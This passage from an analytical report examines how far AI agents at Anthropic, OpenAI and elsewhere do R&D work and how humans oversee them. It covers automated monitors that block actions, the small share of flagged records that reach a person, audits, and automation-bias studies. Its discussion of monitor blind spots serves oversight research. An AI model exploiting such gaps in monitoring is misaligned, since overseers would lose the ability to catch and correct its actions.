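To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records such as chat messages and documents, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains. The two copies could easily share blind spots. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that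 having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method.

Even a perfectly accurate index would measure only who does the work, not who makes the decisions. "Leads" suggests authority, but a researcher who supervises Claude closely and one who approves everything unread could both be at AL4. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, but that figure doesn't measure who made the decisions either.

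According to Anthropic's figures, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person, according to Mint.

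People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged records, and automated systems choose which ones. This is a sensible use of limited attention if the systems choose well, but if they consistently overlook some kind of problem, the people who read the final 50 cases will never see it. Anthropic could test for this by planting known problems among the 30,000 agents and counting how many reached a person.

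Attention is scarce elsewhere in the company too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Instead, they built tools to keep track of the agents. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the share of interactive sessions that consisted of setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

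Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, which supports the premise that human review becomes the slowest step. If the six hours of agent time per hour of human work include that waiting, the agents were active for only about 1.2 of those hours. The waiting also shows that people were still deciding when many agents could continue. The company would get more from its agents if it removed those pauses, so it would be worth tracking whether the 80% falls and what replaces the pauses.

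The junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring has also fallen, from 27% to 9%, Business Today reports. Experts currently get the best results from Claude Code, so a company that trains few new experts may find it harder to supervise its agents in ten years. It could hire experts from other companies, unless those companies had also trained few.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday, up from about one in June. According to an AI classifier, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents still need a lot of steering on complex work.

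The result also means that agents completed a substantial minority of these tasks without any intervention. The intervention figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those that failed because nobody stepped in. OpenAI doesn't say how many interventions corrected a mistake and how many just answered a question.

Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to expand, pause or release systems. This agrees with the finding that Claude Code users make most planning decisions themselves. But word count is a poor measure of influence over priorities, because an agent that analyses a hundred experiments could shape the plan with a single sentence recommending which three to continue.

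An OpenAI finding bears on whether people could go back to relying on human help. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their questions to agents, and one team stopped holding sessions so that it could work on other improvements. The people who can answer the questions are still there, so this is at most an early sign that this human fallback is disappearing. But one would expect the loss to start this way, with everyone making a reasonable choice.

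OpenAI also measured the effect of restricting one group of models. In the week after it tightened security for its Astra models in August, reinforcement learning experiments on them used 59.2% less computing. Experiments on other models used 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction worked as intended on Astra, but total activity hardly changed. A regulator that wanted to slow the research itself would have to restrict other models too.

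Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The auditors could examine the records, which is evidence of ordinary automation, but the public has to take their reasoning largely on trust.

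### Firms and public offices

In November 2026 Anthropic published "Working with AI", a report on interviews with 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* summarises it in Japanese. Only two of the firms said employees had lost their jobs to automation. About two-thirds had reduced hiring because of AI, while ten had hired more. Five had dismissed employees who refused to use AI.

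Those five firms show that workers may not be free to refuse, even when their employer is. Otherwise, the interviews are mostly about how AI is used. Anthropic also chose the firms from its own customers, so it probably missed those that tried AI and gave it up, which would be the best evidence of how hard it is to go back.

When AI began writing first drafts at one law firm, junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn by drafting. To keep expertise from fading, the firm had junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together. This resembles the "strategic friction" that Margaret Mitchell recommended. The firm kept the practice because it wanted competent lawyers later, which suggests that competition doesn't always push firms to remove people from the work.

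From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS, which was not a modern AI agent, to accuse people of benefit fraud. The state later reviewed the accusations and found that 85% of the about 40,000 made by the program alone were wrong, as were 44% of the about 22,600 in which a person had played some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but human involvement clearly didn't guarantee a careful decision.

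The other case is more encouraging. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a program that gives each report of possible child neglect or abuse a risk score, and staff then decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's permission. The staff had their own information, including what the caller had told them. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of a permit application would find it harder to do the same.

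### When the advice is wrong

Experiments can test approval directly by giving reviewers advice that the researchers know is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did this by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showing them suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
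|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 80% | 20% |
| Most experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists had formal authority over every rating, but changing the suggestion often changed their answer, and in that sense the suggestion had much of the real authority.

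The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also missed many faults. People might take more care at work, since neither experiment put anyone at risk, but they would also be busier. The Allegheny staff did better in real cases. This may be because they had access to independent information, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. If that is the reason, a town hall could improve its clerks' review by letting them read an application before they see the agent's recommendation.

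### Which predictions have data

None of these studies measured what AI-run firms buy for their own use. "Project Swap", a study on Anthropic's list of economics research, concerns purchases for people, since its subtitle refers to "when agents trade for us". Growth in agent hours doesn't measure AI-run firms' purchases either, because the agents at Anthropic and OpenAI work for those companies.

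None of the studies had an organisation run its work by hand after years of using agents. According to a HeadTopics headline, American banks are preparing continuity plans in case their AI agents are cut off. Such plans are a useful start, but they don't show that staff could carry them out.

The table sets the evidence against the predictions that differ between the two paths.

| What the two paths disagree about | Data so far | Which way the data point |
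|---|---|---|
| Whether people keep choosing the goals | Claude Code sessions and OpenAI's research | Ordinary automation, mostly in software |
| Whether review keeps up with the agents' work | Automatic approval, interruptions, and He and colleagues' software company | Mixed: people check fewer steps but interrupt more |
| Whether reviewers catch clear errors | Experiments with radiologists and programmers, and two older public systems | Mostly towards decisions passing to AI, with Allegheny as an exception |
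| Whether outsiders can enter or audit | METR's assessment, and Moltbook's rule against people | Mixed |
| Whether people can still do the work unaided | Studies of doctors, but no drills | Unclear |
| Whether overrides last and services follow new goals | Isolated cases, such as Andon Labs' corrections | Too few to tell |
| Whether dropped services return on request | The Stockholm café's pastries | Too few to tell |
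| Whether AI-run firms buy more for their own use | None in these studies | Unknown |
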